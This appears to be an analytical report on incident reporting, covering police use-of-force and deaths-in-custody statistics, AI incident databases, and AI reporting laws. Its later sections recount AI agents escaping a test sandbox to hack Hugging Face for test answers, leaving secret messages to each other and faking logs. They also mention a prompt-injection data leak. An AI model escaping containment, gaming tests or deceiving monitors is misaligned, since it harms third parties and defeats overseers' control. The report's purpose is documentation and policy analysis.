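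The FBI measures participation by the share of the country's police officers who work for agencies that send data. It first put the 2019 figure at 41 percent, but Police Magazine later gave 44 percent and USAFacts' *What FBI data says about law enforcement use-of-force* gives 46 percent. The higher figures may include late reports.

| Reporting year | Share of officers covered | Source |
|---|---|---|
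| 2019 | 41%, later 44% and 46% | HSToday; Police Magazine; USAFacts |
| 2020 | 55% | Police Magazine |
| 2021, part of the year | 57% | Police Magazine |
| 2024 | 80% | USAFacts |
| 2025 | 78% | USAFacts |

In 2025, 12,035 of 19,277 agencies, or 62 percent, took part in the FBI's use-of-force collection, compared with 87 percent for crime in general. The FBI built a free online tool for the collection, so the cost of new software, which kept many departments out of NIBRS, should have been less of an obstacle. If agencies were reluctant to report on themselves, one would expect this lower rate. But the collection is also much newer than the rest of the UCR program, and some agencies may not have made it routine.

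Low participation has kept the FBI from publishing a total number of incidents. The FBI can publish results without conditions only if participating agencies employ at least 80 percent of officers and the nonresponse rate is no more than 30 percent. USAFacts reports that the FBI has never met the threshold for publishing the total, though it also reports 80 percent coverage for 2024. That figure may have been rounded up, or the nonresponse rate may have been too high. If nonresponse means the share of agencies that do not take part, it was 38 percent in 2025.

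For a time it was unclear whether the collection would continue. In December 2021, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that too few agencies were taking part for the FBI to publish the data or keep the collection going past December 2022. The FBI had not assessed other ways to collect the information.

The FBI does publish proportions. About 30 percent of the reported incidents in 2025 involved a death, about 60 percent a serious injury, and about 10 percent gunfire that injured nobody. More than half began when officers were responding to unlawful or suspicious activity. Without totals, these figures cannot show whether police use force more often than five years ago, or which departments use it most.

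The thresholds protect readers from a misleading total, but they also mean that at 78 percent coverage, agencies employing a few percent of the country's officers can keep the national total unpublished by not participating. An agency that didn't want a national total published would therefore have a reason not to report.

Unofficial counts of killings by police fill some of the gap, but their publishers can stop updating them. News From The States reported in 2026 that The Washington Post had stopped updating its database of fatal police shootings, which covered 2015 to 2024. Another database, Mapping Police Violence, still compiles cases from public records and news reports.

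### Estimating the killings that two systems missed

Long before the FBI's use-of-force collection began, two federal programs counted killings by police. The Bureau of Justice Statistics ran the Arrest-Related Deaths program, which relied on a coordinator in each state to find deaths that occurred during an arrest. The FBI collected Supplementary Homicide Reports, in which police agencies give details of individual killings, including killings by officers that the agencies consider justified. Agencies took part in both programs voluntarily.

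Neither program could reveal its own gaps, but a comparison of the two could. Banks, Couzens and Planty (2015), in *Assessment of Coverage in the Arrest-Related Deaths Program*, used a technique called capture-recapture, which biologists developed to count wild animals. They catch some animals, tag them and let them go, then make a second catch and see how many already have tags. The estimate of the total is:

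N = n1 × n2 / m

Here n1 is the number in the first catch, n2 is the number in the second, and m is the number in both.

The same formula works for two lists of deaths. Suppose one list has 50 killings, another has 40, and 20 appear on both. Half of the killings on the second list (20 of 40) are also on the first. If the first list includes half of all killings, and it has 50, the true total must be about 100:

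N = 50 × 40 / 20 = 100

The two lists together contain 70 different killings, because 20 of the 90 entries are duplicates. About 30 killings are therefore on neither list.

This calculation assumes the lists are independent, meaning that a killing on one list is no more or less likely than any other killing to be on the second. Suppose the true total is 100, but both lists get their information from the same clerks, so 32 killings appear on both. The formula then gives 50 × 40 / 32, or about 63. The lists contain 58 different killings, so researchers would conclude that only about five were missing when the real number was 42. But if agencies that reported to one program felt no need to report to the other, the overlap would be too small and the estimate too high.

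The real lists were not fully independent, because some state coordinators relied on the same channels that supplied the FBI. This would tend to make the estimate too low. The fuller technical report, *Arrest-Related Deaths Program Assessment* (Banks, Couzens and colleagues, 2015), says that the size of such errors could not be determined from the available information.

The formula also assumes that every killing has the same chance of being on a given list. To partly address this, the researchers made separate estimates for groups defined by age and by race or ethnicity, then added them up.

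The researchers could not match the lists by name or identification number, so they matched deaths by police agency, year and sex, and then by how closely the date, age and race agreed. They repeated the matching 1,000 times to allow for uncertain pairs, and the estimated coverage varied by less than two percentage points.

The comparison covered eight years, 2003 to 2009 and 2011. The Arrest-Related Deaths program recorded 3,620 killings and the FBI recorded 3,385, with an estimated 1,681 on both lists. The simple formula gives a total of about 7,290 killings, and adding separate estimates for each group gives 7,427.

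Even that figure assumes that an agency absent from both lists had no killings. The researchers made a second estimate on the assumption that the absent agencies resembled those on the lists:

| | If absent agencies had no killings | If absent agencies resembled the others |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated killings by police | 7,427 | 9,937 |
| Share in the Arrest-Related Deaths program | 49% | 36% |
| Share in the FBI's reports | 46% | 34% |
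| Share in neither | 28% | 46% |

The two estimates differ by 2,510 deaths only because the researchers made different assumptions about agencies on neither list. The higher estimate is probably too high. Agencies on both lists averaged 5.2 killings and those on only one list averaged 1.5, so agencies on neither list probably had few. But the lower estimate is correct only if they had none, which Banks and colleagues considered very likely false.

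The Arrest-Related Deaths program improved when its staff began looking for deaths instead of waiting for reports. In 2009 and 2011, they searched the web and news alerts for possible cases and sent them to the state coordinators to verify, so a state could no longer leave out those deaths simply by not reporting them. The program recorded 689 killings in 2011, compared with 404 in 2008, and its capture rate reached 69 percent by the more favorable estimate.

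### A reporting law with a grant penalty

Congress first called for a count of deaths in custody in the Death in Custody Reporting Act of 2000. A new version, the Death in Custody Reporting Act of 2013, was signed in December 2014. It requires states that receive federal Justice Assistance Grants to report every death in prison, in jail or during an arrest. If a state does not comply, the Department of Justice may cut its grant by up to 10 percent (James, 2023, *Death in Custody Reporting Act*).

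The federal audit *Deaths in Custody* (GAO, 2022) compared the states' records for fiscal year 2021 with public sources and found nearly 1,000 deaths that the states potentially should have reported but had not. Of the records the states did submit, 70 percent lacked at least one legally required item, such as the person's age or a description of how the person died. According to NCJA, at least 649 of the missing deaths had occurred during arrests and were already in a public database run by a nonprofit group.

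The department's own review covered a longer period. The Appeal's *DOJ Admits It Has No Idea How Many People Die in Law Enforcement Custody* (2022) gives its findings for the period from October 2019:

| Place of death | Share of deaths missing from the department's data |
|---|---|
| State prisons | at least 18% |
| Local jails | at least 39% |
| Police custody | 62% to 71% |

Fifteen states had reported no arrest-related deaths in nearly three years. Such deaths may be the easiest to miss. A prison or jail keeps a list of the people it holds, so a death there leaves a gap in the list, but no comparable list exists of people the police are trying to arrest.

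Deaths can also be recorded in the wrong category. The Marshall Project reported in August 2025 that the federal data listed the death of George Floyd, whom a Minneapolis police officer killed in 2020, under "homicide", a category for killings by other civilians, instead of under police use of force. The mistake became public only because someone had accidentally posted an unredacted copy of the data on a government website.

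Prison Legal News reported that the department had imposed no penalties for noncompliance. According to GAO, as of August 2022 the department had not even determined which states were complying. The department argued that cutting grants would be "unfair", because a state might have passed on everything it received while local sheriffs and police chiefs withheld their reports. In a department survey, two-thirds of the state officials responsible for the data said they had no leverage over local agencies that refused to cooperate.

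The penalty did take the work away from the office with the most experience. The Bureau of Justice Statistics may collect data only for research, so the Justice Department's lawyers concluded that it could not run a program that might cost states money. The task went to the Bureau of Justice Assistance, which manages the grants but had little experience collecting data on this scale, as The Appeal notes. The department collected no data from the states under the new law for nearly five years.

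The older collection was voluntary for prisons and jails, and it worked much better. The Bureau of Justice Statistics received responses from nearly 100 percent of state prisons and local jails and documented more than 85,000 deaths from 2000 to 2019. The mandatory system missed at least 39 percent of jail deaths. However, a jail can answer every survey and still omit deaths. PennLive reporters found that Pennsylvania jails routinely left out prisoners who died after going to the hospital.

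Voluntary reporting had never worked as well for deaths during arrests, which are more likely to reflect badly on the agency that reports them. The old program still recorded 59 to 69 percent of killings by police in 2011. By the department's own figures, the new system recorded only 29 to 38 percent of deaths in police custody. The later figures also include suicides, accidents and other deaths, so the comparison is imperfect, but it gives no sign that the penalty improved reporting.

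The department asked Congress to let it collect data directly from local agencies, to pay for better record-keeping and to make the penalty mandatory. In December 2023, it issued guidelines for judging whether states comply, and it now requires each state to submit a reporting plan with its grant application. The plans could help in states that have some power over their sheriffs and police chiefs. In 2022, only 15 states had laws requiring jails and prisons to report deaths.

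## How AI incidents reach public databases today

A nonprofit's public database already listed hundreds of the deaths in custody that states failed to report. Similar databases are the main public record of AI incidents. They draw mostly on news stories and get very little material directly from developers.

### Four public records

Anyone can send a report to the AI Incident Database. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 5,866 submissions and found that 84 percent came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors read an article about an incident and submit it, though some also set up keyword alerts or search for cases.

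Human editors decide what to include in the AI Incident Database. Their guide, revised in October 2026, requires a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped cause it, actual harm or a credible near miss, and adequate evidence. To judge causation, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. A chatbot outage without serious consequences does not qualify, nor does an invented legal citation that a lawyer catches in a private draft.

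A near miss counts as an incident only if something outside the system prevented the harm. Editors can record a case in which a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but they usually don't record one in which the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. This rule keeps the database manageable, but it leaves out most cases in which a safeguard worked, and other developers could learn from those.

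The editors write a neutral summary of about 500 characters for each incident. They attach later articles to the same entry, so a lawsuit over a known incident does not create a second entry. Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the database. Incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*), but the total is probably a little lower because editors retire duplicates.

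The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is far larger, with about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026, because software collects and sorts them. A commercial news service processes 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. They also classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label among its articles.

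The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as separate events, so a death and the lawsuit that follows it could become two entries. In September 2025, the OECD was still developing a process for the public to submit reports.

Automatic sorting also lets in items that the AI Incident Database's editors would normally exclude. In November 2026, the monitor's hazards included Norway's restrictions on new data centers and a forecast that Germany could lose 800,000 jobs over 15 years. Its incidents included a survey about American workers whose employers had replaced them with AI and then asked them to return.

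The third record is the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). It accepts public submissions, and people choose its entries. Its definition, quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, covers potential as well as actual harm but requires that an event "becomes public". In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the repository with the AI Incident Database and found 2,872 separate incidents since 2016. The AI Incident Database had roughly 1,600 entries at the time, so more than a thousand of these incidents were probably only in the AIAAIC Repository.

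The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's entries by cause and type of risk. It collects no incidents of its own, so it has the same inclusion rule and gaps as the database.

Developers, like any member of the public, can submit reports to the AI Incident Database or the AIAAIC Repository, and some statements that companies publish also reach the databases. But the people who run these databases don't collect regular reports from developers.

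### Six filters between an event and an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a database as a series of six filters. An event gets through only if it passes all of them:

- **Detection:** harm occurs, and someone can notice it.
- **Attribution:** someone recognizes it as an AI failure.
- **Recording:** someone makes a record, and the record survives.
- **Disclosure:** the record reaches someone who reports it.
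- **Capture:** the database picks up the report.
- **Scope:** the report fits the database's definition.

On March 1, 2026, a Waymo robotaxi reportedly obstructed an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. An ambulance crew would almost certainly notice a car blocking its way, and a car without a driver leaves little doubt that AI was involved. Emergency services normally log their calls, and a mass shooting brings reporters to the scene. Under the editors' guide, interference with an emergency response ordinarily counts as an incident. The event passed all six filters, but the editors did not add it for at least two months.

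As an example of a hidden event, Mengesha and colleagues imagine a non-English-speaking country where a credit-scoring model penalizes people from certain postcodes. A rejected applicant doesn't know that the lender also turned down her neighbors. If she suspects unfair treatment, she may blame a loan officer. The lender's files could reveal the pattern, but the lender has no reason to publish them, and they may be lost when it replaces the model. No single applicant can afford to sue. Even if a local newspaper investigates, the database's contributors may never see the article.

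Even a published study of the lender's decisions might fail the last filter, because the editors' guide classifies a statistical disparity as an "issue" rather than an incident unless the source identifies particular events. The rule prevents vague entries, but it makes it harder to record harms that are visible only in statistics.

Developers also have trouble detecting incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Experts can also struggle with attribution. A presentation from Carnegie Mellon University (2026) notes how hard it is to infer the causes of an AI system's behavior by observing it.

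An incident reaches the database only if it passes all six filters, so differences in the chance of passing each one compound. Suppose a robotaxi incident has a 90 percent chance of passing each filter, and an unfair credit decision has a 50 percent chance. About 53 percent of the robotaxi incidents would reach the database, but only 1.6 percent of the credit decisions. If the two were equally common, the database would hold about 34 robotaxi entries for every credit entry.

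Those percentages are invented, and Mengesha and colleagues do not measure how many events pass each filter. They expect the databases to favor sudden, dramatic harms to individual English speakers with the means to make themselves heard, and to miss slow or diffuse harms to people without those advantages. The editors' guide similarly warns of a bias toward wealthy countries and prominent companies. Both warnings rest on informed judgment about how news works rather than on measurements of the bias.

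### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues compared the databases with an estimate of the true total for one type of harm. In these cases, someone in the United States sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
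| Individual cases in the OECD monitor, without duplicates and general articles | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations of this kind | 2.4 million | 4 million |

The estimate starts with OpenAI's October 2025 figure that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied that percentage to the estimated number of American users of all chatbots. They then multiplied this by the share of undesired responses, which they put at 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent for the rest of the year.

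The total is probably too high. OpenAI measured the undesired responses in what it called "challenging" conversations, which may go wrong more often than others. The method also assumes that every chatbot behaves like ChatGPT. Even if the true number for 2025 were 40,000, a hundredth of the estimate, the AI Incident Database's 12 entries would be only 0.03% of it.

The comparison shows that news-based records provide very little information about how often a chatbot handles such a conversation badly. It does not show that the databases miss nearly every death, because most of these conversations presumably caused no identifiable injury, while the individual cases in the databases mainly involve suicide or self-harm.

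It also shows that the number of entries is a poor measure of the number of harms. Of the 12 entries for 2025, six were about individuals, three described safety tests, and three were broader accounts, including one based on OpenAI's statement about its users. A language model estimated that the 12 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, almost all of them from two of the broader accounts.

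OpenAI's voluntary publication showed more about the scale of the problem than either database did. But the researchers had to apply its figures to the whole industry because, as of May 2026, Google had published nothing comparable for Gemini, the second most widely used chatbot.

### How far the databases overlap

Allmendinger and colleagues removed hazards and duplicates from the OECD monitor before combining it with the other two collections. The combined set contained 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. About two-thirds (6,129) came only from the OECD monitor.

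If the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository together lack two-thirds of the known incidents, each probably misses many of them. Some of the difference may exist because the language models that screened the OECD's entries accepted events that a human editor would reject.

Capture-recapture, which researchers used to estimate killings by police, would probably underestimate the number of missing incidents because these databases depend on much of the same news coverage.

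### What companies told their investors

Allmendinger and colleagues then checked whether the companies involved had themselves disclosed the risks. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important.

The researchers collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed an AI system involved in at least one incident. Language models assigned each incident, and each relevant passage in the filings, to one of 24 types of risk. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model's labels agreed closely with a human coder's. For 1,901 incidents, a company had filed reports before and after the event.

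In half of these cases (950), the company's filings did not mention that type of risk either before the incident or in the next report. In 845 they mentioned it both times, in 99 only afterward, and in seven only beforehand.

Disclosure depended heavily on the kind of harm. Filings covered the relevant risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already disclosed the relevant type of risk in its filings when Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. But its filings mentioned no risk like the one to independent Turkish news outlets, either before or after changes to Google's search algorithms cut their traffic by 60 to 80 percent.

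The share of incidents involving a type of risk that companies never disclosed fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. Some of this improvement may come from standard warnings, because even a general sentence about a type of risk counts as disclosure.

Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 of the 1,901 cases, or 1.7 percent. This is better evidence that financial filings can't replace incident reports than that developers wouldn't report to a clearinghouse. The filings are meant to inform investors, and one bad chatbot answer is unlikely to affect the finances of a company as large as Alphabet, which might still be willing to share the details with a safety body.

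The study cannot show how many incidents the databases miss, because every case in it had already reached one of them. It also covers a narrow group of companies. The study excluded three-quarters of the 9,001 incidents because they involved no SEC-registered company, and five companies account for 76 percent of those that remained. OpenAI, which was not registered, had more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. Malicious use made up 43 percent of all the incidents but only 8 percent of those matched to a registered company.

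The study does show why a list of registered companies is useful. Those companies have to file, so researchers can draw conclusions from what a filing leaves out. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk in advance for 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple for 12 of its 72. Researchers can't draw similar conclusions when a company is missing from the AI Incident Database.

### Why the counts are not rates

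The number of entries in a database depends on three things:

entries = amount of use × incidents per use × share of incidents that reach the database

Readers cannot tell from the number of entries alone which of the three has changed. The AI databases have no roster, no zero reports and, for most types of AI, no public measure of use.

A simple count of chatbot incidents can be misleading because it doesn't account for changes in use. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold from 2024 to 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that relevant conversations tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, while those that went wrong rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. On those estimates, the share that went wrong fell from 60 to 33 percent.

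They are only moderately confident in this result. Their model gave a 59 percent probability that use had risen while harm per conversation had fallen, and a 10 percent probability that both had risen. The trend was unclear in the remaining 32 percent.

The editors' interests also affect the counts. The AI Incident Database added 148 entries from May to July 2026, compared with 108 in the three months to January, according to an earlier *AI Incident Roundup*. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton says he noticed reports of AI-generated videos around its election and then searched back through the local news. His search preserved cases that the international press had largely ignored, but Kosovo's share of the new entries, about a tenth, is not a reliable estimate of its share of AI incidents worldwide.

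Reporting delays can create false trends. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles from July 2014 to February 2025. Reports arrived an average of 170 days late, so the latest months in the database will tend to look safer than they were. Fifty-seven percent of the months had no recorded incidents, and the database alone cannot show whether those months were free of accidents.

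The OECD points out that AI incidents have recently received more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share does not measure the rate of harm, because it depends on what journalists choose to write about. For example, more articles about new products would lower the share even if the rate of harm stayed the same.

### Learning from single cases

The databases' maintainers do not claim to record every AI incident. The AI Incident Database describes its contents as representative of "public incidents", and its editors' guide warns researchers not to use the counts to compare companies' safety without measuring how much each company's systems are used. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* describes the database's aim as making similar incidents less likely to recur. The database is modelled partly on the CVE program, a public catalogue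 of security flaws in software.

A single case can serve that purpose without any statistics. On March 22, 2026, a delivery robot from Serve Robotics reportedly crashed into a Chicago bus shelter after failing to detect the glass. Two days later, a robot from another company, Coco, reportedly hit a bus shelter in the same city. A third company could read the two entries and test its own robots on glass. The entries came too late to help Coco, though, because the editors added both crashes in May or later.

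The maintainers also point to aviation, where investigators have studied accidents for decades. The AI Incident Database cites an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. But that figure depends on a count of passenger miles, and most AI products have no comparable public measure of use.

News reports also often lack the details needed to find a cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) covers incidents involving agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks. Suppose hidden text on a web page tricks an agent into sending someone's private data to a stranger. A news story can report the leak, but an investigator might need the agent's activity log, its written reasoning and details of its security checks to find out why it happened. Developers and deployers hold most of that material, and public databases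 rarely receive it.

### Monitoring incidents like outbreaks

Public health agencies also work with late and incomplete reports, and Abraham and colleagues propose borrowing their methods. Instead of trying to calculate an exact rate, a panel of experts would place each type of AI incident in one of six phases:

1. No evidence that it has occurred
2. Rare
3. Expanding rapidly, without effective controls
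4. Persistently common, without effective controls
5. Persistent, but with controls that reduce the harm
6. Rare because controls are working

The response would depend on the phase. For example, rapid expansion might call for compulsory reporting or audits, while a rare type of incident might need only monitoring.

To help the panel, analysts would first correct the counts for reporting delays, divide them by a measure of use and adjust for media attention. Abraham and colleagues tried this for autonomous vehicles and deepfake fraud. They concluded that the statistical models were inadequate on their own but could inform experts who knew the technology.

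For vehicles, they could use the number of miles driven autonomously in California. For deepfakes, they had to rely on how many users of the code-sharing site GitHub had bookmarked eight popular software projects, with older bookmarks counting for less. Bookmarks may reflect programmers' interest, but they are a poor measure of how many fraudulent videos criminals make. Any error in the measure of use distorts the estimated trend, so the experts would have to use their judgment to compensate for weak data.

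Abraham and colleagues argue that people will draw conclusions from the databases anyway. In 2026, a post on the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, The Guardian reported in a headline that a "study" had found such fraud happening on an industrial scale. A formal panel would at least have to explain its reasoning, although Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that analysts could disagree on the boundaries between phases.

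Mengesha and colleagues offer a simpler method, which compares two periods to see whether use and harm per use have each risen or fallen. It doesn't require a complete count, because errors that stay the same across both periods largely cancel out, as they do in the FBI's crime trends. But the share of incidents that reach the databases can change quickly, as the Kosovo entries show.

Their method also allows analysts to decline to answer. They could not classify the trend in AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams, partly because attackers do not identify themselves and failed attacks go unreported. For harms too private or diffuse to reach the news, such as bad advice to a suicidal user, they recommend population surveys and data from the companies that run the systems.

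## Legal duties and voluntary channels for AI developers

Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most capable AI models to report certain severe incidents to the state. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. Congress has debated a national reporting system but has not created one. Most of what the public knows about failures inside AI companies still comes from the companies' voluntary statements.

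### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to frontier developers, companies that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a general-purpose model. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

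An event is a critical safety incident if it fits any of four descriptions:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

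A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

Only the fourth description covers an event that harms nobody. If a thief copied a model's weights and no one was hurt, the developer would have no duty to report it. Nor would the developer have to report a model that escaped control and did $900 million of damage, unless the model had injured someone or deceived the developer in the way the law describes. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal user is harder to classify, because someone may die but the developer has arguably not lost control of the model. The definition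 also excludes most incidents in the public databases, such as deepfake scams.

A large frontier developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each failure to report, which is at most 0.2 percent of that revenue. Smaller frontier developers must report too, but the penalty clause does not mention them, so they are in a similar position to police departments in the many states whose reporting laws had no penalty.

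The public cannot obtain the reports through records requests. Cal OES or the attorney general may share them with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. According to CalMatters (2025), the state may first remove details that companies call trade secrets. Starting in 2027, Cal OES must also send the Legislature and the governor an anonymized, aggregated annual summary. Because the law covers so few companies, the agency may struggle to describe an incident usefully without revealing which company was involved.

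### Has California received any reports?

Cal OES has not published a count of the reports it has received. Its web page for the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially.

At a legislative hearing on August 10, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether the portal had received any reports. Jonathan Snow of Cal OES did not give a number but said his staff were working with OpenAI and Anthropic on recent incidents, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, quotes Bauer-Kahan as saying at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

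The first annual summary may contain a count, but zero would be hard to interpret because SB 53 does not require developers to report that they had no critical safety incidents. A developer that had none and one that concealed an incident would both file nothing.

Large developers have a separate duty that is the closest equivalent to a police agency's monthly return. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose, they must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Cal OES can notice a missing summary if it knows which companies should send one. However, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) warns that when a duty depends on a risk assessment, a company can reduce what it has to report by assessing less, unless the law also sets minimum standards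 for the assessments.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. An earlier version set its reporting threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Sidhu and colleagues note that the final version uses California's definition of a critical safety incident instead. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition, so an event that one of the three state laws doesn't cover probably won't be covered by the other two.

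Under New York's law, large frontier developers will have 72 hours to report incidents, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). New York has also opened a register of these developers, which a clearinghouse could use as a roster.

The Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). An auditor who examined a company's internal logs might find incidents the company had not reported, much as researchers found unrecorded hate crimes by rereading police files.

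The European Union's AI Act has a much lower threshold. Under Article 73, a "serious incident" is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems. It requires a report when even one person is badly injured, and potentially when a credit-scoring model discriminates, but not for near misses. An amendment has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), so Article 73 will probably produce few reports before then.

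The general-purpose models that frontier developers train come under a separate part of the AI Act, with its own reporting template. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, including a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, a category that Article 73 lacks.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
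|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act, New York | Large frontier developers | New York State | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
| EU code of practice | Signatories that develop the most capable general-purpose models | EU and national authorities | As for Article 73, plus 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches |

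### The Hugging Face breach

The American state definition had its first public test in July 2026. On July 16, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on two of its models, one unreleased, had carried out the break-in.

Arnold and Llerena recount that OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities in an isolated environment, with some safeguards switched off. The agents got onto the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test, apparently without being told to. The intrusion lasted from July 9 to July 13, according to the California Assembly's background paper for the August hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026).

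OpenAI's statement came 12 days after the intrusion began, so it would have met California's 15-day limit. But Snow told the hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all had incidents of this kind, and he described their public disclosures as voluntary.

Arnold and Llerena thought it less clear whether a duty applied. They ruled out the three descriptions that require harm, since the breach had injured nobody and done limited financial damage. The fourth raised three questions:

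- **Did the agents deceive OpenAI?** In July, the public had no evidence of whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.
- **Did the exemption for evaluations apply?** KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagreed, because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking in a closed environment, not an attack on a real company. The wording of the law supports them, since it exempts only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behavior itself.
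- **Did the breach demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk?** They considered this the hardest condition to meet, because the breach was so far from the mass injury or billion-dollar damage that the law describes.

Stronger evidence of deception came in late August, when METR and Redwood Research, two research organizations to which OpenAI had given access, published an investigation. According to Mission Local's account of it, the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks very much like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring, so the main remaining reason to think that no duty applied is the question of catastrophic risk. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every security breach connected with an AI developer.

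The sequence shows a circular problem in the definition, which Arnold and Llerena had pointed out in July. Without the details a report would supply, officials often can't tell whether a model deceived its developer or whether an event shows increased risk.

### What the companies volunteered

OpenAI's announcement is only modest evidence that voluntary reporting works, because Hugging Face had already made the breach public. Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases where its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. It notified the organizations and published an account on July 30.

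Other incidents took longer to emerge. Mission Local cites a September Reuters report that tied OpenAI's agents to a previously undisclosed attack on a German website in May. That month, the Australian government said that OpenAI had taken 84 days to report a breach of the national health-care system, according to *OpenAI Defends Safety Record Amid Hack Fallout as Trump Touts AI Self-Regulation* (2026), which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review. That is more than five times as long as California allows for reporting a critical safety incident.

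KQED warned in July that silence from other developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, did not mean they had had no similar events. Meta had disclosed one by August 10.

OpenAI also set the terms of the outside investigation. METR and Redwood Research could examine only 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular behavior in May. They agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report covered the agents' behavior in much more detail than the company's. The arrangement was similar to a police department choosing which of its shootings an outside reviewer could examine.

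In August, OpenAI called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed the law before it passed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

### A voluntary national hub

The most developed plan for a voluntary American clearinghouse is the national AI Incident Reporting Hub, which Croxton, Robusto and colleagues proposed in June 2024 in *Message Incoming*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists. Robusto also argued for it in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, a memo for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

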